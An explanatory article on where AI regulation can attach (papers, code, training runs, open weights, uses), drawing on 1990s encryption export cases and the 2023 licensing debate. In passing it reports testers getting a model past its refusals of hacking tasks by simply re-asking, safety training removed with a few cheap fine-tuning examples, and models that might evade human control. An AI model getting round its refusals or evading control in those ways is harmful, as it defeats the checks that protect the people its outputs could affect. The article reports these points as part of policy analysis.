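# What AI regulation should target: open research, open-source code, open-weight models or frontier development as a whole

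## What a rule on AI can attach to

AI regulation consists of the laws, government orders and official standards that control how people build, share and use artificial intelligence. Recent efforts mostly concern general-purpose models, which produce text, images or computer code on request and which other people can adapt to many tasks. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, China and elsewhere have written or proposed rules for these models.

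"Regulate AI" can mean limiting a few companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train a single model, or it can mean banning the sharing of papers and files. People who understand the phrase differently can argue for a long time without disagreeing about any particular bill. To tell which meaning fits a given bill, one has to identify its regulatory target, which is the thing the rule attaches to, such as a publication, a file, a training run, a company or a use.

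### From a paper to an application

Take an invented language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and follow it from idea to product.

Open research means methods and findings that anyone may read and build on. For example, researchers at a university or a company might publish a better way to arrange or train a neural network. A government that wanted to intervene here would have to restrain authors and publishers, by reviewing papers before publication or forbidding them to publish certain findings. Most people subject to such a rule would never have trained a large model.

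Engineers then turn the method into code. Some of it prepares the training data, some trains the model, and some, called inference code, runs the finished model. Much of this software is open source, meaning that anyone may use, study, change and share it. A rule on code could forbid publishing it or require a license to export it, and would bind programmers and the websites that host their work. Such a rule would also be very hard to limit to particular AI systems, since a student's image classifier and a leading company's next model may rely on the same training library.

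The training run comes next, when the developer passes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the network on a large cluster of chips. Few organizations can afford the largest runs, so a rule at this step binds only a few. It could make the developer notify a regulator before starting, secure the data center, or keep the run below a certain size. It could also make chip owners report who rents their chips. Rules on frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, often attach here, though each law sets its own threshold.

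Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. A model is closed if the developer keeps this file and sells or grants access to the model, and open-weight if anybody can download the file. A rule could require developers to test a model before releasing its weights, forbid the release or export of the weights, or require companies that keep the weights to protect them from theft.

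Somebody has to run a model on servers before ordinary users can use it. The developer or a chosen partner does this for a closed model, but anyone with the hardware can do it for an open-weight one. The operator sees users' requests, and a rule can require it to keep logs, filter dangerous requests or cut off abusers. Hosting a model and releasing its weights are separate acts, so a regulator could put a condition on either one without regulating the other. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026 and promised the weights by November 4, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi).

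Last, a hospital or a bank builds an application on the model. A rule on uses might require a doctor to check each diagnosis, or forbid a lender to discriminate. It binds the hospital or the bank, and it can apply in the same way whether the model is open or closed.

### Why open weights are not open source

A programmer can read, understand and edit source code, but nobody can tell what a model will do, or why, by reading the billions of numbers that make up its weights. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), a classification scheme from the Linux Foundation, treats weights as data. Under this scheme, an ordinary open-source license covers a model's architecture, which engineers write as software, but is poorly suited to the weights.

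A person who downloads a model's weights can run the model and fine-tune it (train it further to change its behavior). Rebuilding it from scratch requires the training code and data, which developers usually withhold. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives Meta's Llama models as an example: Meta publishes the weights and inference code under restrictive license terms but keeps the training code. People still call such models "open source". *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) notes this usage when quoting the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called open sourcing "sheer catastrophe". A programmer who took that phrase literally would think he was attacking shared software.

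The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. Those freedoms mean little without the materials, so the Open Source Initiative requires three things of the developer:

- the parameters, including the weights;
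- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, but they must make the description of the data public. The same conditions apply to anyone who wants to call weights alone "open source".

Almost no well-known model meets the definition. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list Llama and Mixtral among the commercial models that do not comply, and OLMo and Pythia among the examples of open-source AI. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the data that the definition requires. Full release is possible, though. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released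 the weights, data and training code.

Many releases fall between a bare file of weights and the Swiss release. White and colleagues classify them by completeness and openness, which the word "open" conflates. Completeness is how many of 17 listed parts of a model the developer has released. Openness is whether each part carries a license without restrictions on use. A model qualifies for a class only if every part the class requires is released under such a license.

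| Class | What the developer releases | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, a technical report, test results and short descriptions of model and data | Run, study, modify and pass on the model |
| II, Open Tooling | All of that, plus code for training, inference and evaluation, and the evaluation data | Check the developer's claims and debug the model |
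| I, Open Science | All of that, plus the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and weights saved during training | Inspect and reproduce the whole process |

License terms can keep even a very complete release from counting as open. BLOOM, a model from the research collaboration BigScience, came with weights, data and code. White and colleagues still call it only "source-available" because its license limits how people may use it, though another scheme they discuss counts it as open. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) interpret both the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation as treating openness as a spectrum. This is a little imprecise, because the Initiative's definition is a pass-or-fail test, and the Linux Foundation's framework has grades for how much a developer releases but none for licensing.

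The definition a lawmaker chooses determines whom a rule covers. An exemption for "open-source AI" that follows the Initiative's definition leaves out nearly all the well-known downloadable models. An exemption that requires only downloadable weights could take in a large share of the more than 200,000 text-generation models that *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) counted on the sharing site Hugging Face.

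### Why nobody can take a release back

A developer keeps little control over a file once it is out, as Meta learned early with its first Llama model. On February 24, 2023, the company announced the model and offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials. By March 3, somebody had leaked them to the public. Meta at first fought to have the copies taken down, Björkegren recounts, but in July it released the next version for open download.

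Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual wrongdoers, but copies remain on private machines. The developer of an open model also can't fix a flaw for everyone, as the operator of a closed model can, because each user decides whether to install the new version. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but can't undo the release.

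Developers who release a model's weights lose the safeguards that depend on control over access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists monitoring, request filters and user bans among these in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often undo that training easily. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times.

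License terms are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese users used Meta's models for military purposes that the license explicitly prohibited.

Permanence also has benefits. AISI notes that no provider can alter or withdraw a downloaded model, so a hospital or a laboratory can depend on it, and can run it without sending private data to anyone. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. A release's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow, is a separate question. Because a release is irreversible, any condition on it has to apply before the upload. Afterwards, a government can regulate only the people who host, modify or use the copies.

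### How to measure a training run

Lawmakers who want to single out the largest models need something to measure, and many have chosen training compute: the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For language models there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains the factor of six. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, adding 4 more. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the operations for each repetition are counted too.

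The invented model had 70 billion parameters. Suppose its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Two common legal thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The invented model uses 63% of the lower figure and about 6% of the higher one, so neither threshold would cover it, although it is far beyond what a hobbyist could train. Work at the method stage can use far less compute. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, describes a training run that Epoch AI puts at about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 900,000 times less than the invented model. Neither threshold would have covered that work, despite the paper's great influence on the field.

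Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, for which the formula should count only the active parameters. Such a model contains a number of sub-networks, the "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters in the other experts add no arithmetic for that token. Which parameters are counted can decide whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) links to it under the tag 1.1T-A55B, which apparently stands for 1.1 trillion parameters in total and 55 billion active. If Amazon used 15 trillion training tokens, a number chosen purely for illustration, counting every parameter gives 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost ten times the lower threshold. Counting only the active ones gives about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half that threshold.

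Outsiders can often make only a rough estimate of the computing power used to train a model. If a developer does not publish the size of the model and its data, Epoch AI works from the number of chips, the days they ran and their likely speed, and it attaches margins of error from a factor of 3 to a factor of about 31. A regulator therefore depends on the developer's own count when a model is near a compute threshold.

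Compute is also an imperfect proxy for capability. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from work done after initial training and from letting a model calculate for longer before it answers. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

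The compute used to train a model is the same whether the developer later keeps the weights private or releases them. A threshold based only on compute therefore applies equally to open-weight and closed models, and it will cover an open-weight model as soon as someone trains one with enough compute.

### How close open-weight models are to the frontier

By late 2026, "open" and "frontier" models overlap, so a law can't treat them as two separate groups, as it could if open-weight models were all small or years out of date. On a September 1, 2026 ranking that Mozilla reproduces, the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open.

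Raschka measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on November 4, and it grew with each day that passed without a better open-weight model to replace it. Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the lag behind the true frontier is longer.

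General scores can understate how far open-weight models lag in the areas that worry governments most. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by four months on average since January, on an index that combines many tests of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives a lag of six to seven months on a separate cybersecurity index as of October 16, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model.

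AISI published the results of its hacking tests in July. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also built simulated computer networks for models to attack. One attack takes 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic that was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It puts less weight on the network results because it has few such networks and they lack the active defenders that a real attacker would face.

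AISI's July figure and Epoch AI's October one come from different tests of different models, so comparing them does not show that the gap had stopped closing. A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability, because a model only a few months behind can be much less capable when the leading models are improving quickly. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had recorded, and AISI does not claim to know how soon open-weight models will match them. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged the same GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, yet "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

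The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers may be tuning their models, deliberately or not, to the public questions.

All of these figures are for the very best open-weight models, and most open-weight models are very different. Among the ten text models downloaded most from Hugging Face in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others. Tse and colleagues, writing for the research organization Concordia AI and for Z.ai itself, therefore limit their safety framework to open-weight models whose abilities in risky domains approach or match the frontier, to spare everyone else the friction. Whether a law can do the same depends partly on how it defines "frontier". A law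 that covers only the single best model at any moment will usually miss open-weight models, while one that covers every model above a fixed line will apply to them some months after it applies to closed models.

People who lose track of a rule's target can make two opposite errors. The first is to treat a rule on frontier companies as a rule on all open work. A duty that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP does not apply to the author of a paper, the maintainer of a training library or the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model. The second is to treat an exemption for open work as harmless at the frontier. An exemption meant for students and small laboratories may also cover a model that can attack computer networks about as well as the best closed model of six months earlier. The exemption would then remove the duty to test that model before release, when a test could still stop the release.

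## Encryption export controls in the 1990s and the status of published code

For much of the 1990s, the United States required a license to export encryption software, as it did for weapons. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Like released model weights, the software was something anyone could copy. Three Americans, Phil Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, sued over the rule. Opponents of rules on open-weight models now apply the plaintiffs' central argument, that code is speech, to weights.

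### What the export rules attached to

The State Department's Munitions List covered articles that nobody could export without its permission, including cryptographic software, tanks, radar and body armor. Officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and drug smugglers would use American encryption to hide messages from US intelligence agencies. In December 1996 President Bill Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which still required licenses. Its rules treated posting encryption source code on the internet as exporting it, unless the author took precautions against foreign downloads.

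Printed code was exempt from the export controls, and Karn, a network engineer, set out to show how strange this was. In February 1994 he asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several strong ciphers. The department said the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code, and the department declared the disk a "defense article". In *The Applied Cryptography Case*, Karn (2000) joked that the government apparently believed foreigners could not type in the code from the book.

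The rules therefore applied to encryption in machine-readable form. Defenders said the rules targeted a function, and the National Security Agency wanted software controlled "solely on the basis of what it does". Opponents said the rules targeted scientific publication. Both were right, because the same license requirement applied to a company selling a finished product and to a professor posting homework. Software vendors told the National Research Council that they had good reason to keep their complaints to themselves, since the officials they would be criticizing also decided their license applications.

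### What the courts held

Karn lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Charles Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protects source code. He upheld the control anyway because the government wanted to keep encryption from foreign intelligence targets, not to suppress any idea on the disk. American courts call such a rule content-neutral and uphold it if it is within the government's power, serves an important interest and restricts speech no more than that interest requires. Karn objected that controlling his disk protected nobody because the code was already available abroad. Richey refused to weigh this because he regarded it as a foreign policy judgment for the president. He also noted that typing or scanning the code from the book took more time and effort than using the disk. The D.C. Circuit sent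 the case back to the lower court in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) after the Commerce Department took over encryption export controls.

Bernstein got much further. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The government restricted the export of encryption but not of one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is very hard to reverse, and Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of a hash function. When Bernstein asked whether he needed a license to publish his work, the State Department said he needed one for the source code, a set of instructions in plain English and even his academic paper. It dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

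District judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she ordered the government in August 1997 not to enforce the rules against anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but suspended the order during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit upheld her ruling by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999).

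Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion distinguishes source code from object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes. She reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for machines, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code can also control a computer, but Fletcher answered that a useful function does not remove the protection of whatever the code expresses. The license was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts treat as the most serious restriction on speech. The licensing system was also badly designed, because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied if they referred an application to the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

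Fletcher kept the holding narrow. She wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code. Judge T.G. Nelson dissented because he thought of encryption source code mainly as a tool. He argued that most people who download it want to use it and that few could read it if they tried. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rule violated his own rights as an academic, but he objected to striking it down for everyone.

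The opinion lasted less than five months. The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel, and most of the Ninth Circuit's active judges agreed. Chief Judge Hug's order of September 30 in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion, so it is not binding precedent. Bernstein recounts on his website, cr.yp.to, that before the rehearing could take place, the government added a large exception to its rules and the case went back to Judge Patel's court. At a hearing in October 2002, the government backed away from the remaining restrictions, and the court dismissed the case as unripe, meaning there was no concrete dispute to decide.

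Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website of his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that its controls covered four of his five programs. He could export a chapter of his textbook in print, but an electronic copy would need a license if it contained controlled code. A district judge ruled against him, finding encryption source code too functional for First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He wrote that the code's function matters at a later stage, when a court weighs the government's reasons for a restriction and the government has to show that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. Martin did not decide whether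 the encryption rules met that standard, because the government had just rewritten them.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* took effect on January 14, 2000. It let anyone post open-source encryption code without a review if, by the time of export, they sent the bureau the code's internet address or a copy, which they could do by email. Bans on dealing with embargoed countries stayed in place, but posting code where anyone might download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to those countries. Karn let the court dismiss his case as moot because he had got nearly everything he wanted.

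When Karn wrote that June that two appellate courts had held source code to be protected speech, the Ninth Circuit had already withdrawn its opinion, leaving only *Junger*. That decision establishes that source code counts as speech in the states of the Sixth Circuit, but it does not rule out all restrictions on it. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that barred a website from posting a program for decrypting DVDs or linking to it. The government backed down on the encryption rules before any appellate court had struck them down in a final ruling.

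### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions in the export rules matter more to most AI researchers than the court cases do. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software or technology that its owner has made available to the public without restricting its further spread. Release through a library, at an open conference or on a public website qualifies.

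The other exclusion covers fundamental research and applies before publication. Its policy basis is National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Ronald Reagan issued as the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Officials worried that adversaries were acquiring sensitive technology through American universities, while scientists worried about censorship. The White House summary, kept by the Reagan Library (1985), commits the administration to leaving the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If the government needs secrecy, its main tool is classification. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned that the directive and its cover memorandum left a loophole for new controls.

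The directive covers federally funded work, but the export rule that puts the idea into practice has no such limit, so research at a company's laboratory can qualify. The Bureau of Industry and Security now runs these controls. Its *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research whose results people ordinarily publish and share, and for which the researchers have accepted no secrecy for commercial or security reasons.

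Suppose a university group finds a way to train language models with half the usual compute. Under the published-information exclusion, its members may send the manuscript to a foreign journal, present it at an open conference and post the paper and code online, regardless of who downloads them. A foreign doctoral student may also work with the group on the results before they are published. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but the fundamental-research exclusion applies because the group intends to publish.

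If a company offers to pay for the work, it may ask to check the paper for patentable inventions or for company secrets included by accident. If it gets the right to block publication, the group loses the exclusion for as long as that right lasts. Any confidential software the company lends the group is not covered either, because the exclusion protects only the results of the research. LBNL, a national laboratory in Berkeley, California, reminds its staff that the exclusion covers only technical data, so it does not apply to shipping a controlled chip. If the group founds a start-up and keeps the code secret, the code comes under the export rules, though whether it needs a license depends on the item and its destination.

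If model weights count as software or technology, a developer that posts them for anyone to copy has a good claim that they fall under the exclusions for published material. Export law is therefore less likely to cover open weights than closed ones, even though adversaries can get open weights more easily. When the Commerce Department later wrote a rule for weights, it applied only to closed ones. License terms might complicate the claim to publication, because a developer that limits who may pass the weights on has arguably not published them in the sense of the exclusions.

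However, the published-information exclusion has exceptions that show how a government could regulate open weights. Encryption is still one of them. BIS exempts public encryption source code from the export rules only after the author has sent the email notice. The other exception covers files that are ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm. These remain controlled even when somebody has posted them online, although a drawing of the same gun in a library book is not. The distinction is the same as the one between Karn's book and disk, but the text now specifies the feature that worries the government, which is that a machine can use the file directly. A rule on published weights could work the same way without restricting papers or training code, as long as it defined the dangerous weights precisely.

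### Whether weights are speech

Fletcher's reasoning is hard to extend to weights. She protected source code because people write it for other people to read, and nobody writes or reads a model's weights that way. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. That puts weights closer to object code, on which Fletcher took no position.

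Others think the First Amendment does apply. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), sent to a Commerce Department agency that was studying open weights, argues that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. An article in the legal publication Lawfare goes further, treating laws on large language models as regulations of pure speech that would have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law. The argument covers only language models, not systems that play Go or predict how proteins fold.

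That claim seems too strong, because a file that produces text is not itself the text. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) defends constitutional protection for what chatbots write, against an early ruling by a judge who doubted it. Even if TechFreedom is right about chatbots' answers, a government might still be allowed to regulate the file that produces them. Its motive would matter, though. Richey upheld the control on Karn's disk because officials did not care what ideas were on it. A ban on weights would be much easier to challenge if it were based on the model's unwelcome political answers than if it were based on its skill at breaking into computers.

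A better argument for protecting weights draws on the comparison between source code and a musical score. Few people can read a score, and Martin protected source code because a community of specialists communicates with it. AI researchers also exchange weights, so that others can test their claims or study how a model works inside. A scientist who releases a small model to demonstrate a flaw in a training method is making a point to colleagues, with the weights as part of the evidence, whereas a company that releases a large model for millions of people to run is mostly distributing a tool. Nelson's dissent is consistent with this distinction, since he would have let an academic claim protection for his own publication without freeing every export of the same kind of code. Rozenshtein's position is too, since he denies only a *general* right to distribute weights.

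Suppose a court did find weights expressive enough to protect. A law that required a license before release would then be open to attack as a prior restraint, and its procedure could decide the case. Fletcher measured the encryption rules against three safeguards that the Supreme Court had laid down for film censors in 1965:

- the official must decide within a short, fixed time;
- a court must be able to review the decision quickly;
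- the censor must go to court and prove that the restriction is justified.

Judges disagree about whether the last of these applies to every licensing scheme. There is also a narrow national security exception for publication that would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government never claimed that Snuffle met this standard. It might claim that a model that can attack computer networks does, and the damage could well be irreparable, because nobody can recall published weights. Direct and immediate damage would be harder to prove for a general-purpose tool, because its effects depend on what its users decide to do.

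In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, written on October 28, 2026, Vagle considered it still unclear whether weights are speech, but argued that any regime that licenses them should have First Amendment protections regardless. By Fletcher's standards, those protections would include written grounds for refusal, a firm deadline and quick access to a judge. These are sensible requirements for a licensing office even if weights turn out not to be speech.

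The deadline is difficult to set because the law has to say what happens if the government has not finished testing a model by then. Letting the developer go ahead risks a mistake that nobody can undo, while holding the model back until the tests are done brings back the open-ended delay that Fletcher condemned. The choice hardly mattered for Snuffle, since one more encryption method on the internet would have changed very little.

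### Encryption, centrifuges and weights

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, doubts that controls on weights would work, whatever the courts decide about speech. Gomes argues that export controls work reasonably well for physical goods that inspectors can trace but badly for software, as the American attempt to contain encryption showed. Open weights are files that spread instantly, so they "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium. Gomes concludes that governments should build their controls into chips instead.

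The comparison works well for weights that are already public. Karn's code was available on foreign websites for years while he still needed a license to export it on disk, and Meta could not stop its first Llama model from spreading either. The encryption controls collapsed partly because of copying, but also because the Bureau of Export Administration wanted to protect privacy and promote electronic commerce, and because the government was still defending lawsuits.

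The strongest argument against the comparison concerns the time before release. One student wrote Snuffle, and its source code takes up fewer than four printed pages. A foreign programmer who could not get the code could write something similar from Bernstein's paper. Nobody can write a large model that way. The 70-billion-parameter model of the previous section would fill 140 million pages at 500 numbers to a page, and training another from the paper describing it would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which very few organizations can manage. Gomes cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. A government has a much better chance of stopping a file from spreading when it knows everyone who could make one. In this respect unreleased weights are somewhat like enriched uranium, which is also scarce and takes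 an expensive plant to produce.

Having few producers helps only if all of them cooperate, though, and one country can't license another's releases. If Chinese developers keep releasing weights only a few months behind the best closed models, an American ban on open release would mostly delay the spread of a given ability. The delay could still be useful, for instance by giving defenders time to fix flaws a new model can find, but it is a much smaller benefit than keeping the technology out of reach. A court that followed *Junger* could ask the government to show that the benefit is real.

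The harms differ too. The government feared that encryption would leave its agencies unable to read the messages they intercepted. The same software protected everyone else's bank details and private letters, and Fletcher thought the public's interest in it might raise constitutional questions of its own. A capable model can do harm more actively, by helping somebody break into a network, and its safety training can be undone cheaply. In one experiment that Gomes cites, researchers did so with only ten examples and less than $0.20. They used the developer's own fine-tuning service on a closed model, so the weakness is not limited to open weights, but a company can shut down a service. The argument over encryption therefore does not settle the one over weights, because somebody could consistently support free publication of every cipher and still want a test before the release of a model that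 can attack a hospital's computers.

Gomes's remedy, controls built into new chips, could reveal a huge training run, which needs thousands of chips in a few places. It would do little about a small model downloaded and run at home, and Gomes concedes that chips without such controls will stay in use for years. Running models is also getting cheaper. By one estimate that Gomes quotes, the price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Chip controls are therefore more promising for frontier training, where weights are least like encryption, than for downloaded copies, which the comparison fits best.

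## The licensing proposals of 2023 and the call to regulate uses instead

In 2023 people again proposed licensing software, this time the most capable AI models. The encryption rules had required a license to send code abroad, while the new proposals would have required one to release a model and perhaps to train it. Opponents answered that governments should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. The two main proposals, a chief executive's testimony and a white paper, had no legal force, but the same arguments returned in fights over bills, beginning with California's SB 1047.

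### What Altman asked the Senate for

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, alongside witnesses from IBM and New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He suggested licensing and testing requirements for the "development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities (AIwire, 2023). Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* quotes his plan for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", enforce safety standards and withdraw the license if necessary.

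The trigger for licensing was therefore what a model can do. A capability threshold is harder to apply than one based on compute, because someone has to test the model to find out whether the rule covers it. Small developers would have been exempt as long as their models stayed below the threshold. GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies, including his own, that were able to train the largest models.

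A capability threshold applies to open-weight and closed models alike, but a license that an agency can withdraw works much better for a hosted service than for downloaded weights, which nobody can recall. An agency that took this into account would have to be much stricter before an open release than before a closed one.

The law firm Pillsbury lists the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing.

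### What *Frontier AI Regulation* added

In July, the much more detailed *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called for special rules on general-purpose models that could threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. Some of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at universities and research institutes. Authorship did not imply agreement with every claim.

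The word "could" matters in this definition because the developer would have to take precautions before anyone knew what the model could do. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that the definition was too vague for a law. They thought one simple option was to exempt every model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so that small and academic developers would know the rules didn't apply to them. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone. That threshold would probably have covered nobody until Grok-3 came out, nineteen months after the paper.

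They also saw a loophole in which a developer could release the weights of a model trained just below the threshold and somebody else could train it past that point. As a possible remedy, they suggested minimal requirements, which they did not specify, for openly releasing models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute. That would extend the rules on release down to 10²⁴ FLOP. The invented 70-billion-parameter model, at 6.3 × 10²⁴, would then need to meet some conditions before its developer released the weights, although no rule would apply to training it.

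Developers above the line would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably they could be controlled, let outside experts examine them, keep watching for new risks after release, and report to the government. To enforce these rules, a regulator could fine companies, or the law could require a license to deploy a model widely, as it does for medicines. A second license, for development, might require a company to protect its model weights from theft and assess risks before a training run. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities and warned that it might be excessive for the models of 2023.

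They used "open-source" for any model that people can freely get online, even under a restrictive license. They called such releases an important public good, but thought it might be prudent to hold back dangerous models until "safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". Their comparison was with security researchers, who keep a software flaw secret until the vendor has had time to fix it. The proposal contains no outright ban on open weights. Its effect on them follows from the treatment it suggests for each level of risk:

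| Risk found | Example given | Suggested treatment | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | No extra restrictions | Release allowed |
| None found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Keep weights from high-risk parties and monitor, for example for 12 months | Release delayed |
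| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps develop vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Check who the users are, limit fine-tuning, monitor use | Release impossible in practice, since nobody can enforce these limits on a download |
| Severe risks | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No deployment, perhaps deletion | No release |

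### What the opponents argued

The best-known objection is that governments should regulate applications rather than technology. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and invests in AI, explained the distinction in a letter to his readers, *Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023). He counted a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others build on, as technology, and a chat website or medical device that uses the model as an application. He wanted good rules for applications but thought that rules for the technology would slow it down needlessly. He thought that AI, like electricity, has far more good uses than bad ones.

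Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, made a longer argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which began as a critical review of Anderljung and colleagues' paper. He had earlier given them feedback on their ideas. Howard (2023) points out that a model only turns numbers into other numbers, and can do nothing until someone connects it to a system that acts. The law normally punishes the person who misuses a general-purpose tool, not its maker. Howard thinks nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as nobody can build a pen that will never write a blackmail letter. He still wanted rules for high-risk uses, checks before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and disclosure of how developers built their models.

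Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected mainly to the timing. "Regulating research and development in AI is incredibly counterproductive," he told the Financial Times in October 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He thought AI could not yet learn as well as a cat, and compared regulating it to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them, Gizmodo reported. His objection weakens as models improve, whereas Ng's is meant to apply however capable they become.

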